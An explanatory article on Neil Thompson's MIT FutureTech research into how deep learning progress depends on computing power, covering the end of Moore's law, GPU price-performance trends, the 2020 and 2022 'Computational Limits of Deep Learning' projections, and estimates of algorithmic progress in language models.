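# Neil Thompson's research on the computational limits and economics of deep learning

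## What does Neil Thompson study, and why does the end of Moore's law matter to it?

Neil Thompson is a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies how far progress in computing, especially in artificial intelligence, depends on computing power, what that power costs, and how much of it better methods can replace. He directs MIT FutureTech, a research group he founded in 2019, and holds posts at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and at its Initiative on the Digital Economy, part of the Sloan School of Management. He co-writes most of his papers, often with a colleague as lead author.

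Thompson trained in both economics and computing. He took undergraduate degrees in physics, economics and international development at Queen's University and a master's in economics at the London School of Economics. At Berkeley he earned master's degrees in computer science and statistics and a doctorate in business and public policy. Before FutureTech he was an assistant professor of innovation and strategy at Sloan. According to *Neil Thompson*, his profile page at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, FutureTech has attracted over $25 million in funding and has more than 110 researchers, which makes it one of the largest research groups at MIT.

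### What training a model involves

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It uses multiplication and addition to turn an input, such as a stretch of text, into a prediction, such as the probability of each possible next word. Training is the search for parameter values that make the predictions good. The parameters start out random. A program runs a batch of examples through the network, compares the predictions with the right answers, and expresses the error as one number, the loss. It then works backwards through the network to find which small change in each parameter would reduce the loss (a procedure called backpropagation), makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch.

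Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single multiplication or addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six FLOPs per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of these are used to make the prediction and four to work backwards from the error. Training a network with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶, FLOPs.

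Loss measures how well a model predicts, which is only indirectly what users want, so researchers also score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss or error as a function of compute, data or size. A simple one has the form L = aC⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. The exponent b is usually small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Calculations like this led Thompson and his co-authors to ask in 2020 whether deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, would become too expensive to improve.

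Three things can supply the extra compute, or do the work of it:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOPs per dollar × gain from better algorithms

The second term is hardware efficiency, and the third is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same performance with fewer FLOPs. Because the terms multiply, a lab that doubles its budget, buys chips that deliver 1.4 times as many FLOPs per dollar, and finds a method that needs half the compute gets 5.6 times as much effective compute. Spending can jump within a year if funding is available. Hardware efficiency improves more slowly, but for half a century it improved so regularly that most programmers could take it for granted.

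### Why chips stopped improving at the old pace

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The number went on to double about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. For decades, smaller transistors also needed less power, a trend called Dennard scaling, so manufacturers could run them faster without overheating the chip. To illustrate the result, Charles Leiserson, an MIT computer scientist who has worked with Thompson, compares two Apple computers in his lecture slides *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018). The first, from 1977, ran at 1 megahertz and sold for $1,395, and the second, from 2004, ran at 1.8 gigahertz and sold for $1,499.

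Dennard scaling broke down around 2004. Transistors kept shrinking, but faster clocks would have produced more heat than a chip could shed. Manufacturers instead put several processing cores on each chip, which helps only if the software can divide its work among them. Thompson's MIT Sloan faculty page, *Neil Thompson*, lists two 2012 papers on the switch to multicore chips and what it meant for firms. Since then, miniaturization has also run into physical limits.

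The end of Moore's law greatly slowed improvements in chip performance per dollar. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2019) used US price statistics to show that the improvement fell from 48 percent a year in 2000–2004 to less than 10 percent a year after 2008. Over a decade, 48 percent a year compounds to a 50-fold gain, and 10 percent to about 2.6-fold.

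### Room at the top

If the transistor no longer delivers, other parts of the computer might. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, an article in *Science*, made that case. They call semiconductor physics and chip fabrication the "Bottom" of computing, and software, algorithms and hardware architecture the "Top". Their argument is that decades of free speed allowed waste to pile up there. Programmers reuse general code for narrow jobs, for instance, and then build on the result. By MIT CSAIL's *Science paper*, a press release on the article, twenty layers of such reuse, each 80 percent as efficient as custom code, leave a program about 100 times slower than it could be. (The exact figure is 87.)

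Their best-known example is the multiplication of two large matrices, the operation at the core of neural networks. Mytton, in *Paper notes*, a reader's summary of the article, reports that rewriting four lines of Python in C made the calculation 47 times faster, and that full optimization made it 62,806 times faster. Leiserson's lecture goes through a similar exercise step by step, for matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on an 18-core server. The timings differ from those in the article, but the lecture shows more clearly where the speed comes from. The last two rows below are from a later edition of the slides by FastCode (2024).

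| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over Python | Share of the machine's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 118 | 0.093% |
| Compiler optimization | 55 | 385 | 0.30% |
| All 18 cores in use | 3.0 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Work divided to reuse nearby data | 1.3 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
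| Vector instructions | 0.7 | 30,272 | 23.5% |

The speedup in the fourth row comes from a small change, swapping the order of two loops. The computer stores each matrix row by row, and the processor fetches numbers from memory in contiguous blocks. A loop that runs down a column uses one number from each block and discards the rest. After the swap, the program reads along the rows and does the same arithmetic six and a half times faster.

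Ordinary software should expect a smaller speed-up than 62,806-fold, and AI software a smaller one still, because naive Python is close to the worst possible starting point. Emery Berger, a computer scientist who cited the example on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, noted that Python programs can avoid much of the slowdown by calling libraries written in C. Neural-network software already does this, with libraries that Nvidia tunes for its own chips. The gain also comes only once, since a program that already runs near the machine's peak can't get much faster. In the abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and Thompson expect "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" gains with diminishing returns, whereas Moore's law sped up everyone's programs on a regular schedule.

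### The end of the common chip

The hardware part of the "Top" is mostly specialization, which means making chips that do fewer things but do them better. Thompson and Svenja Spanuth think this changes the economics of all computing. Economists call a technology general-purpose when it has so many uses that market growth and technical improvement can drive each other for decades. Early computers served a few rich customers, such as the military, whose purchases paid for better chips. Better chips attracted more buyers, who paid for further improvements. Nearly everyone ended up using the same kind of processor, so an improvement made for one user reached all of them.

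Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle also runs in reverse. When general chips improve slowly, fewer people replace them, less money comes in for the next generation, and improvement slows further. Specialized chips also become a better buy. Suppose a custom chip is ten times faster than a general one for some task. When general chips were improving 48 percent a year, they would have caught up in about six years, and few firms would have paid to design a chip with such a short useful life. At 10 percent a year, the advantage lasts about 24 years. Each user who switches to a specialized chip takes revenue away from general chips, which makes switching more attractive for the next user.

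Manufacturing costs have the same effect. Of the 25 companies that made leading-edge chips around 2000, three were still making the necessary investments when Thompson and Spanuth wrote. A new plant cost about $7 billion, and designing and launching a new generation of chips cost about another $7 billion. They calculated that if these trends continued, the market would support only one manufacturer by some time between 2026 and 2032. They used this projection to argue that the trends could not continue and that chipmakers would have to release new generations more slowly.

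Specialized chips suit calculations that can run in parallel, follow a regular pattern, access memory infrequently and tolerate low precision. Deep learning fits this description unusually well, so it moved into what Thompson and Spanuth call the fast lane. They expected the slow lane to hold users whose algorithms fit badly, or whose demand is too small or too scattered to cover the cost of a specialized chip.

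### How fast the fast lane is

AI developers train most of their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games but are also good at multiplying matrices. For the FutureTech study *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), including Thompson, collected the specifications of 102 datacenter GPUs released between the mid-2000s and 2025 by Nvidia, the dominant supplier. They fitted an exponential trend to each specification.

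| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit operations per second | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 years |
| Release price | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| 16-bit operations per dollar | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit operations per dollar | 31.3% | 2.5 years |

The row for 16-bit operations per dollar matters most because developers do much of their training at that precision. People loosely use "Moore's law" to mean a doubling every two years at constant cost, and in that sense the old pace has more or less survived for AI despite the trouble with transistors. Nvidia kept up that pace by adding circuits for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and units that multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once in 2017, which together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. It also built bigger, hotter and more expensive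 chips. Its top model drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025.

The 40.8 percent figure may be generous. Some of the gain came from switching to less precise numbers, which cannot continue for long because there are only so many bits to remove. The figures are also theoretical peaks, which a chip does not reach when it has to wait for data. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, and per dollar it has improved by only 7.8 percent a year. Other researchers put the growth in 16-bit performance 26 to 37 percentage points lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap to those studies' wider mix of seldom-used devices and separate treatment of the matrix units. That criticism seems fair if the question is what AI developers have been able to buy.

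In the same data, scientific simulation is a good example of a field in the slow lane. Many simulations need 64-bit precision, which AI does not. The 64-bit performance of Nvidia's best chips peaked in 2022 and has fallen since, as the company gave the space to other circuits. Nvidia, the leading supplier, was no longer designing for the scientists who had benefited from the GPU boom. In 2025 the top chip from its rival AMD was 63 times faster than Nvidia's at 64-bit work.

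### One model, three dates

In MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Thompson, Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson work out how much such rates add up to over a lifetime. Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text. Claude Opus is a current language model from Anthropic, and Brown and Fogelson assume that training such a model takes 10²⁶ FLOPs. They estimate only what the arithmetic would have cost, leaving aside the data and algorithms that Shannon lacked.

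For 1946 they use ENIAC, the first programmable general-purpose electronic computer. It cost $487,000 to build, and nine years of electricity at full power adds about $237,000. At 500 FLOPs a second, it could perform about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations in those nine years. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $9 billion trillion in 2026 dollars, some 70 million times the world's current annual output. For 2012 they use Titan, then the largest supercomputer, at a quarter of its peak speed over seven years. The same computation would have required 67 Titans running for all seven years and cost about $12 billion. For 2026 they assume rented Nvidia H100 chips at $1.50 an hour and 40 percent of peak speed, which gives a cost of $105 million.

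According to the post, cost fell 719 trillion-fold between 1946 and 2012, but its own inputs give about 720 billion-fold, so the published figure is a thousand times too high. The post calls the 114-fold fall from 2012 to 2026 "mere", though much of the contrast comes from comparing 66 years with 14. Hardware efficiency improved by about 51 percent a year before 2012 and 40 percent a year after. Even the 40 percent somewhat overstates recent progress, because Titan's rated speed is for 64-bit arithmetic and the H100's is for 16-bit.

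Brown and Fogelson also compare these gains with growth in investment, which they put at 1.5-fold a year before 2012 and 4.3-fold a year since. Those look like growth rates for training compute, which already include the effect of cheaper hardware. MIT FutureTech reports on its website that training compute doubled every 20 months before 2010, or 1.5-fold a year, and every six months afterwards, or fourfold a year. If Brown and Fogelson's figures do describe training compute, it grew about 420 billion-fold from 1946 to 2012, and cheaper hardware was enough to account for all of that growth. Since 2012 it has grown about 740 million-fold, with hardware contributing a factor of 114 and higher spending the remaining factor of about 6.5 million.

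## What did "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" argue, and how has it held up?

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) argued that deep learning had advanced mainly by using more computing power, and that continuing this way would soon cost more than anyone would pay. Chips were improving too slowly to keep up, so labs were buying more of them and running them for longer. The claim that progress depends on computing power has held up well, but the forecast that its cost would soon hold deep learning back has not. Some of the projections changed by many orders of magnitude within two years.

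### Why better performance should cost so much

The theoretical part of the paper sets a minimum price for improvement. The authors define performance as one divided by the error, so halving the error doubles the performance. The price follows in three steps:

1. Error falls slowly as data grow. With n training examples, the root mean squared error (the typical size of a model's mistakes) falls at best in proportion to 1/√n. Halving it takes at least four times as many examples.
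2. Parameters grow with data. Deep networks benefit from having more parameters than training examples, which is called overparameterization. Noisy Student, a record-setting image classifier of the time, had 480 million parameters and 1.2 million labeled images. To keep the same surplus with four times the data, a network needs four times the parameters.
3. Training cost is proportional to parameters multiplied by examples. Four times as many of each means 16 times the compute.

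In general, cutting the error by a factor of k takes at least k² times the data and k⁴ times the compute.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" uses a simulation in linear regression, a much simpler method than deep learning, to show how flexibility increases the data and compute a model needs. The simulated data had 1,000 possible explanatory variables, only 10 of which mattered, and the paper compared how many observations different models needed to reach the same accuracy. An "oracle" model that used exactly the right 10 variables needed 15 observations. A "flexible" model that estimated the effects of all 1,000 needed 1,500. A "regularized" model also included all 1,000 but was penalized for relying on many of them, and it needed 175. Regularization saves a lot of data but much less compute, because the computer still has to process all 1,000 variables. Training has a similar regularizing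 effect on neural networks.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" also tested an "expert" model with nine of the right variables and one wrong one. The model learned quickly and then stopped improving, because more data could not make up for the missing variable. Experts rarely know every variable that matters, which is the argument for using flexible models even though they need more computation.

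The theory supports the fourth-power exponent only loosely. A language model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens is not overparameterized. The fourth power still follows if developers increase parameters in proportion to data, but they need a reason other than overparameterization to do so. The 1/√n rule also concerns avoidable error, the gap between a model's error and that of the best possible predictor, but benchmark scores include errors that no model could avoid, such as disagreements with a wrong answer key.

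### What the published models showed

Thompson and his coauthors collected 1,058 papers to see how much computing power past improvements had required, and concentrated on five benchmarks. ImageNet tests whether a model can sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and MS COCO tests whether it can find and outline objects in a scene. SQuAD 1.1 tests whether it can answer questions about Wikipedia passages, CoNLL 2003 whether it can identify the names of people, places and organizations in news stories, and WMT 2014 whether it can translate.

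Few papers reported how much compute they had used. Even for ImageNet, the best-documented benchmark, the authors found 166 models but could count the operations for only 62. They used two measures. One was the number of operations in a single pass through the network, which leaves out how long training lasted. The other, "hardware burden", multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, which overstates the work done if chips sit idle. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

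log(1/error) = α + β × log(compute)

Compute therefore rises as performance to the power 1/β. On ImageNet, this exponent was 9 (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 13.9) when compute was measured by number of operations, and differences in compute explained 43 percent of the variance in performance. The exponent was about 14 when compute was measured by hardware burden. Halving the error would take 16 times the compute with an exponent of 4 (the theoretical minimum), 512 times with an exponent of 9, and about 16,000 times with an exponent of 14.

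*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, gives an example. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous, on two GPUs in five to six days. By 2018 another network, NASNet-A, had half AlexNet's error rate but used more than 1,000 times as much compute. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase. The remaining factor of about 170 came from using more processors or running them longer, which raised the cost.

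### The same dependence in other fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson, Ge and Manso looked for the same pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They related performance in each to the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variance explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
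| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil drilling (BP) | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

They concluded that steady improvement takes exponential growth in compute, but this depends partly on how improvement is measured. Elo, the chess rating system, is logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by about four, so the same result is a power law when measured in odds.

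The shares of variance attributed to compute are also probably too high. Algorithms and computers both improved over the same decades, and a regression on compute alone can't separate their effects. For chess, it leaves only 12 percent of the variance for everything else. Yet Thompson and his coauthors also mention a study in which a modern chess program, running on a single ordinary 1994 computer, would have matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue needed vastly more computing power to beat him. The protein result is based on only five models, including AlphaFold 2, and the oil result on only one of the four companies they intended to include.

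Thompson and his coauthors argue that more computing power causes better results, and they point to engineers' own experiments as support. The US weather agency, for example, can let a forecast run for twice its usual time to test whether a computer twice as fast would improve it. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't establish the exact shares in the table.

### The projections and what they meant

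In 2020 the best ImageNet error rate was 11.5 percent. "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" extended its fitted power law and calculated that reaching 5 percent would take 10²⁸ FLOPs and cost about $10¹¹ ($100 billion) on the hardware of the time. An exponential curve, which fit the existing data about equally well, gave 10³⁶ FLOPs and $10¹⁹. For an error rate of 1 percent, the power law gave 10³⁷ FLOPs and the exponential 10¹²⁹. Those last two estimates differ by 92 orders of magnitude, so the data don't determine how much compute would be needed.

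The $100 billion figure also does not follow from the exponent of 9 that Thompson and his coauthors emphasized. At that exponent, going from 11.5 to 5 percent error takes about 1,800 times the compute, which would have cost roughly $2 billion. The paper's multiplier was 100,000, which matches the exponent of 14 from the hardware measure. The Spectrum essay presents the ninth power and the $100 billion together, so a reader could easily assume that one leads to the other.

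Thompson and his coauthors did not expect anyone to spend these sums. They claimed that deep learning could not reach the targets "along current trends", and that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or accept slower progress. They took the gap between the theoretical exponent of 4 and the measured 9 as a sign that better methods might exist. In the essay, they asked whether it was reasonable to extrapolate so far and answered "Yes and no", because the numbers were imprecise but conveyed the size of the challenge. An MIT CSAIL news item, *The computational limits of deep learning*, said more starkly that deep learning was "reaching its computational limits". The paper itself made a bold claim about timing that later events could test, describing progress along current lines as "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

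### Criticism and the 2022 revision

The sharpest early criticism came from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, in a July 2020 comment on an Alignment Forum post about the preprint. He complained that Thompson and his co-authors had ignored existing research on scaling, in which researchers train the same kind of network at many sizes and measure how its error changes. Instead, he wrote, they had been "grabbing random datapoints from the overall literature". Another commenter later objected that the paper did discuss such research. Branwen replied, correctly, that it did so only in a version posted two years after his comment.

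In that version, from July 2022, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues enlarged the dataset, added a section on other scaling studies, and expanded their count of operations to cover all of training. The ImageNet results changed considerably.

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers collected | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| Exponent by count of operations | 9 | 12 |
| Variance explained by that measure | 43% | 71% |
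| Exponent by hardware burden | 14 | 11 |
| Best error rate at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Compute for 5% error, power law | 10²⁸ FLOPs | 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| Cost of 5% error, power law | $10¹¹ | $10⁹ |
| Cost of 5% error, exponential | $10¹⁹ | $10¹⁴ |

The two measures of compute now roughly agreed, and the fit was much better. The projected cost of reaching 5 percent error had fallen a hundredfold, partly because the best models were already closer to that target.

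In reply to the scaling literature, "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" argued that experiments on a single design can mislead. Researchers often take a good large model and shrink it. If the small versions are very bad, the curve is steep and the design seems to benefit greatly from compute. NASNet's published results, for instance, imply an exponent of 5.3. Extending that curve to the compute of one of the largest vision models gives an error rate of 6.85 percent, more than two points better than the actual record. The paper takes the absence of any such NASNet as a sign that the curve does not continue. This is suggestive, but nobody had trained a NASNet that large. The paper's comparison with EfficientNet, a family of networks close to the best available at most levels of compute, is stronger evidence. EfficientNet's exponent was 12.3, almost the same as the 12.2 the paper found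 for the whole field on a comparable measure.

Branwen said he was not impressed by the new material. His point about pooled data raises a question that the revision only partly answers. The regression pools small, efficient networks with huge ones built to set records, and old methods with new ones. The revision checks the first problem by fitting only the 10 percent of models that got the most from their compute, and the exponent barely changes (11.9). Allowing for the year of publication raises it to 15.5, and three years of better methods have about the same effect as ten times the compute. The headline figure of 12 therefore reflects more compute and better methods together, and with methods held fixed, compute alone improved performance less than that figure implies.

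### What happened to the targets

The table gives the paper's first target for each benchmark and each version's power-law estimate of the cost of reaching it. Error is 100 minus the benchmark's score. For translation and object detection, this is not the percentage of wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Best error, 2020 | Target | Cost projected in 2020 | Cost projected in 2022 | Best error, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
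| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | $10¹¹ | $10⁹ | 9.0% |
| MS COCO | 46.7% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10⁶ | 36.7% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4.6% | 2% | $10⁷ | $10¹² | 9.4% (stricter scoring) |
| CoNLL 2003 | 6.5% | 2% | $10³⁵ | $10²² | 5.4% |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 54.4% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | None | 53.6% |

No model had reached any of the targets by 2022, but the projected costs of reaching them were very unreliable. The projection for MS COCO, an object-detection benchmark, fell from a quadrillion dollars to a million in two years. The 2020 curve implied that lowering the error from the record of 46.7 percent to 38.7 percent would take thousands of times more compute. Researchers had passed 38.7 percent by 2022, and the revised curve estimated that this took 10²² FLOPs, less than the 2020 curve had given for the old record. Thompson and his coauthors dropped the projection for translation because the models varied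 too little in compute to support one. The apparent decline for SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, comes from a switch to counting only exact matches, so its two projections aren't comparable.

ImageNet is the only one of the five benchmarks whose record can be followed to 2026, and that record has hardly improved. The Spectrum essay projected from recent trends that the error rate would fall to 5 percent by 2025. In May 2026, CoCa, the record holder in the 2022 revision, still ranked first on CodeSOTA's online leaderboard, *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), with 91.0 percent accuracy, or a 9.0 percent error rate. Smaller models have come close. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) reports that EVA-02 exceeds 90 percent accuracy with 304 million parameters, fewer than Noisy Student had, though EVA-02 learned from another trained model,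 and the computation used to train that model should count too.

Errors in ImageNet's labels are a simpler explanation for much of this than the stagnation that Thompson and his colleagues predicted. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives examples, such as a digital watch labeled "stopwatch" and a warplane labeled "projectile". Many photographs also show several objects, but only one label is accepted as correct. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues note that the best models already score above 95 percent on newer sets of labels. By that standard, they have met the 5 percent target.

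Some relabelings give lower scores. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), a model with 90.7 percent accuracy on the original labels scored only about 91 percent on a revised set called ReaL. The gain depends on how the new labels treat ambiguous pictures, so it's hard to say exactly how much models can still improve.

Harder tests derived from ImageNet also contain many mislabeled images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard and found that 42 to 48 percent of the five most accurate models' errors were on images it had flagged as mislabeled. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that benchmarks derived from ImageNet have label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times that of the original.

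Label errors distort the extrapolation as well as the score. Suppose that 4 of ImageNet's 11.5 points of error in 2020 were unavoidable. The improvement to 9 percent would then have removed a third of the avoidable error, although the measured error fell by only about a fifth. A power law fitted to the measured error makes progress appear to require more compute as models approach the 4-point floor. It also predicts that a finite amount of compute would bring the error below that floor, which is impossible.

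Cost also doesn't explain the stalled record well, because developers now pay for training runs as large as those the revision described as prohibitive. The revision estimated that reaching 5 percent error on ImageNet would take 10²⁶ FLOPs. FutureTech's own calculation for Claude Opus, a current language model, assumes the same amount of compute and arrives at a cost of about $105 million on rented chips. At that rate, even the 10²⁸ FLOPs projected in 2020 would cost about $10 billion, a tenth of the original estimate. Developers have spent their compute on general-purpose language models, which can write, program and answer questions about images, rather than on slightly better photograph classifiers. The revision had excluded generative language models because their output often has no single right answer, so its data omitted the part of the field that was about to grow fastest.

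In the Spectrum essay, Thompson and colleagues cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an early sign that training costs were becoming a constraint. OpenAI had found a mistake in its setup but decided that retraining the model was not feasible because it would cost more than $4 million. Companies have since spent far more on training because the resulting models are far more useful. In late 2026, the best models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

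## How much of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and how much from more computing power?

The 2022 revision of "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" equated three years of better methods for image classifiers with a tenfold increase in computing power. Thompson and his colleagues have since tried to measure the gain from better methods for language models. They first modeled it as a steady improvement that was the same at every scale, but their later experiments suggest that most of it came from two changes that help far more at large scale than at small.

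### Algorithms across computer science

Thompson began with ordinary algorithms, whose computing requirements can be worked out mathematically. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. They compared how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. To sort a million items, a method that takes n² steps needs a trillion steps, while one that takes n log n needs about 20 million.

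Just under half of the algorithm families hardly improved at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. The rate of improvement also depended heavily on the size of the problem.

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The survey covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, so it excludes neural networks. But methods that help little on small problems and a great deal on large ones turned out to be important in language models too.

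### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study that Thompson co-wrote with researchers at the institute Epoch AI, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model could avoid. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, and that this benefit grows by a constant percentage each year. They fitted the formula to the models to estimate that percentage, and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

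At that rate, better algorithms gave a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for a little under 60 percent of that growth. In a separate calculation that divided up the fall in loss, compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent.

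Ho and colleagues called the 22,000-fold extrapolation naive, and their data showed no gain that large. They also warned that some methods might work only at large scale, and that they couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. Later work has confirmed both warnings.

Estimates of algorithmic progress may also be biased because labs choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are, as Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If labs with better methods use less data, models trained on smaller datasets will do surprisingly well, and the regression will underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best labs also have the largest datasets, the bias is reversed. Ho and colleagues estimated the exponent β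 at 0.04, while controlled experiments put it near 0.37. Based on this gap, Whitfill suggested, as a first pass, that Ho and colleagues had overstated progress about ninefold.

The ninefold correction applies to the annual rate of progress, which compounds, so it would shrink the total gain from a factor of 22,000 to about 3. That can't be right in full, because experiments on a single innovation have found a larger gain. Whitfill also cautioned that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Still, Anson Ho, the study's lead author, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

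### Taking the gain apart

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with old and new methods to find where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They have since revised this FutureTech study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

They defined the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), whereas earlier work had mostly treated it as a single number. If an old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new method needs C/f(C) to reach the same loss. If f(C) is 2 for every C, the new method always halves the compute needed. If f(C) rises with C, the innovation is scale-dependent, and developers with more compute gain more from it.

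Their first experiments used a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. The researchers replaced modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Rescaling the network's internal signals before each layer's main calculation, rather than after it, had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters, had reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by a factor of 1.44. Other changes had smaller effects.

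Gundlach and colleagues then compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times less. They suggest that modern components are built to work together, so an old part does more harm in a modern network than it did in an old one. Estimates that multiply published gains may therefore be too high. Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, they reached a gain of only about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

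To look for the rest, they trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. After they subtracted an estimated unavoidable loss of 1.9, the remainder fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore removes 19 percent of the Transformer's avoidable loss and 14 percent of the LSTM's. The Transformer's compute advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute a little more than doubles this advantage.

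The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide extra compute between parameters and data. In 2020 an influential study by Kaplan and others advised spending it mostly on more parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and others showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain from this change, assuming developers had followed the old advice. The gain is modest for small models and grows for very large ones.

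They extended all of these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a 2023 training budget.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 recipe | 352 | 72% |
| Correction of the recipe | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The total gain of 3,360 is, apart from rounding, the product of three gains (352, 3.7 and 2.6), so their shares of the total are calculated from their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes, with gains of 352 and 3.7, account for 88 percent. The remaining gain of 2.6 combines about 1.3 from all the tested refinements to the Transformer since 2017 with a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the network for each token.

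### Progress compared with what?

When an algorithm's gain depends on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a lab trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer of the same design every year, each time with 4.1 times the previous year's compute, the historical growth rate for notable models. Compared with an LSTM, its models appear to improve by 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's lead grows with compute. A 1,000-fold lead would become 1,630-fold after one year. Compared with a Transformer without the experts, the same models have a twofold advantage every year, so their rate of improvement is 0 percent.

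Both figures are correct, but only the first looks like progress in algorithms, even though nobody in the example has invented anything. Ho and colleagues' method would count much of that lead as algorithmic progress, because it grows over time and their formula has no other term to account for it.

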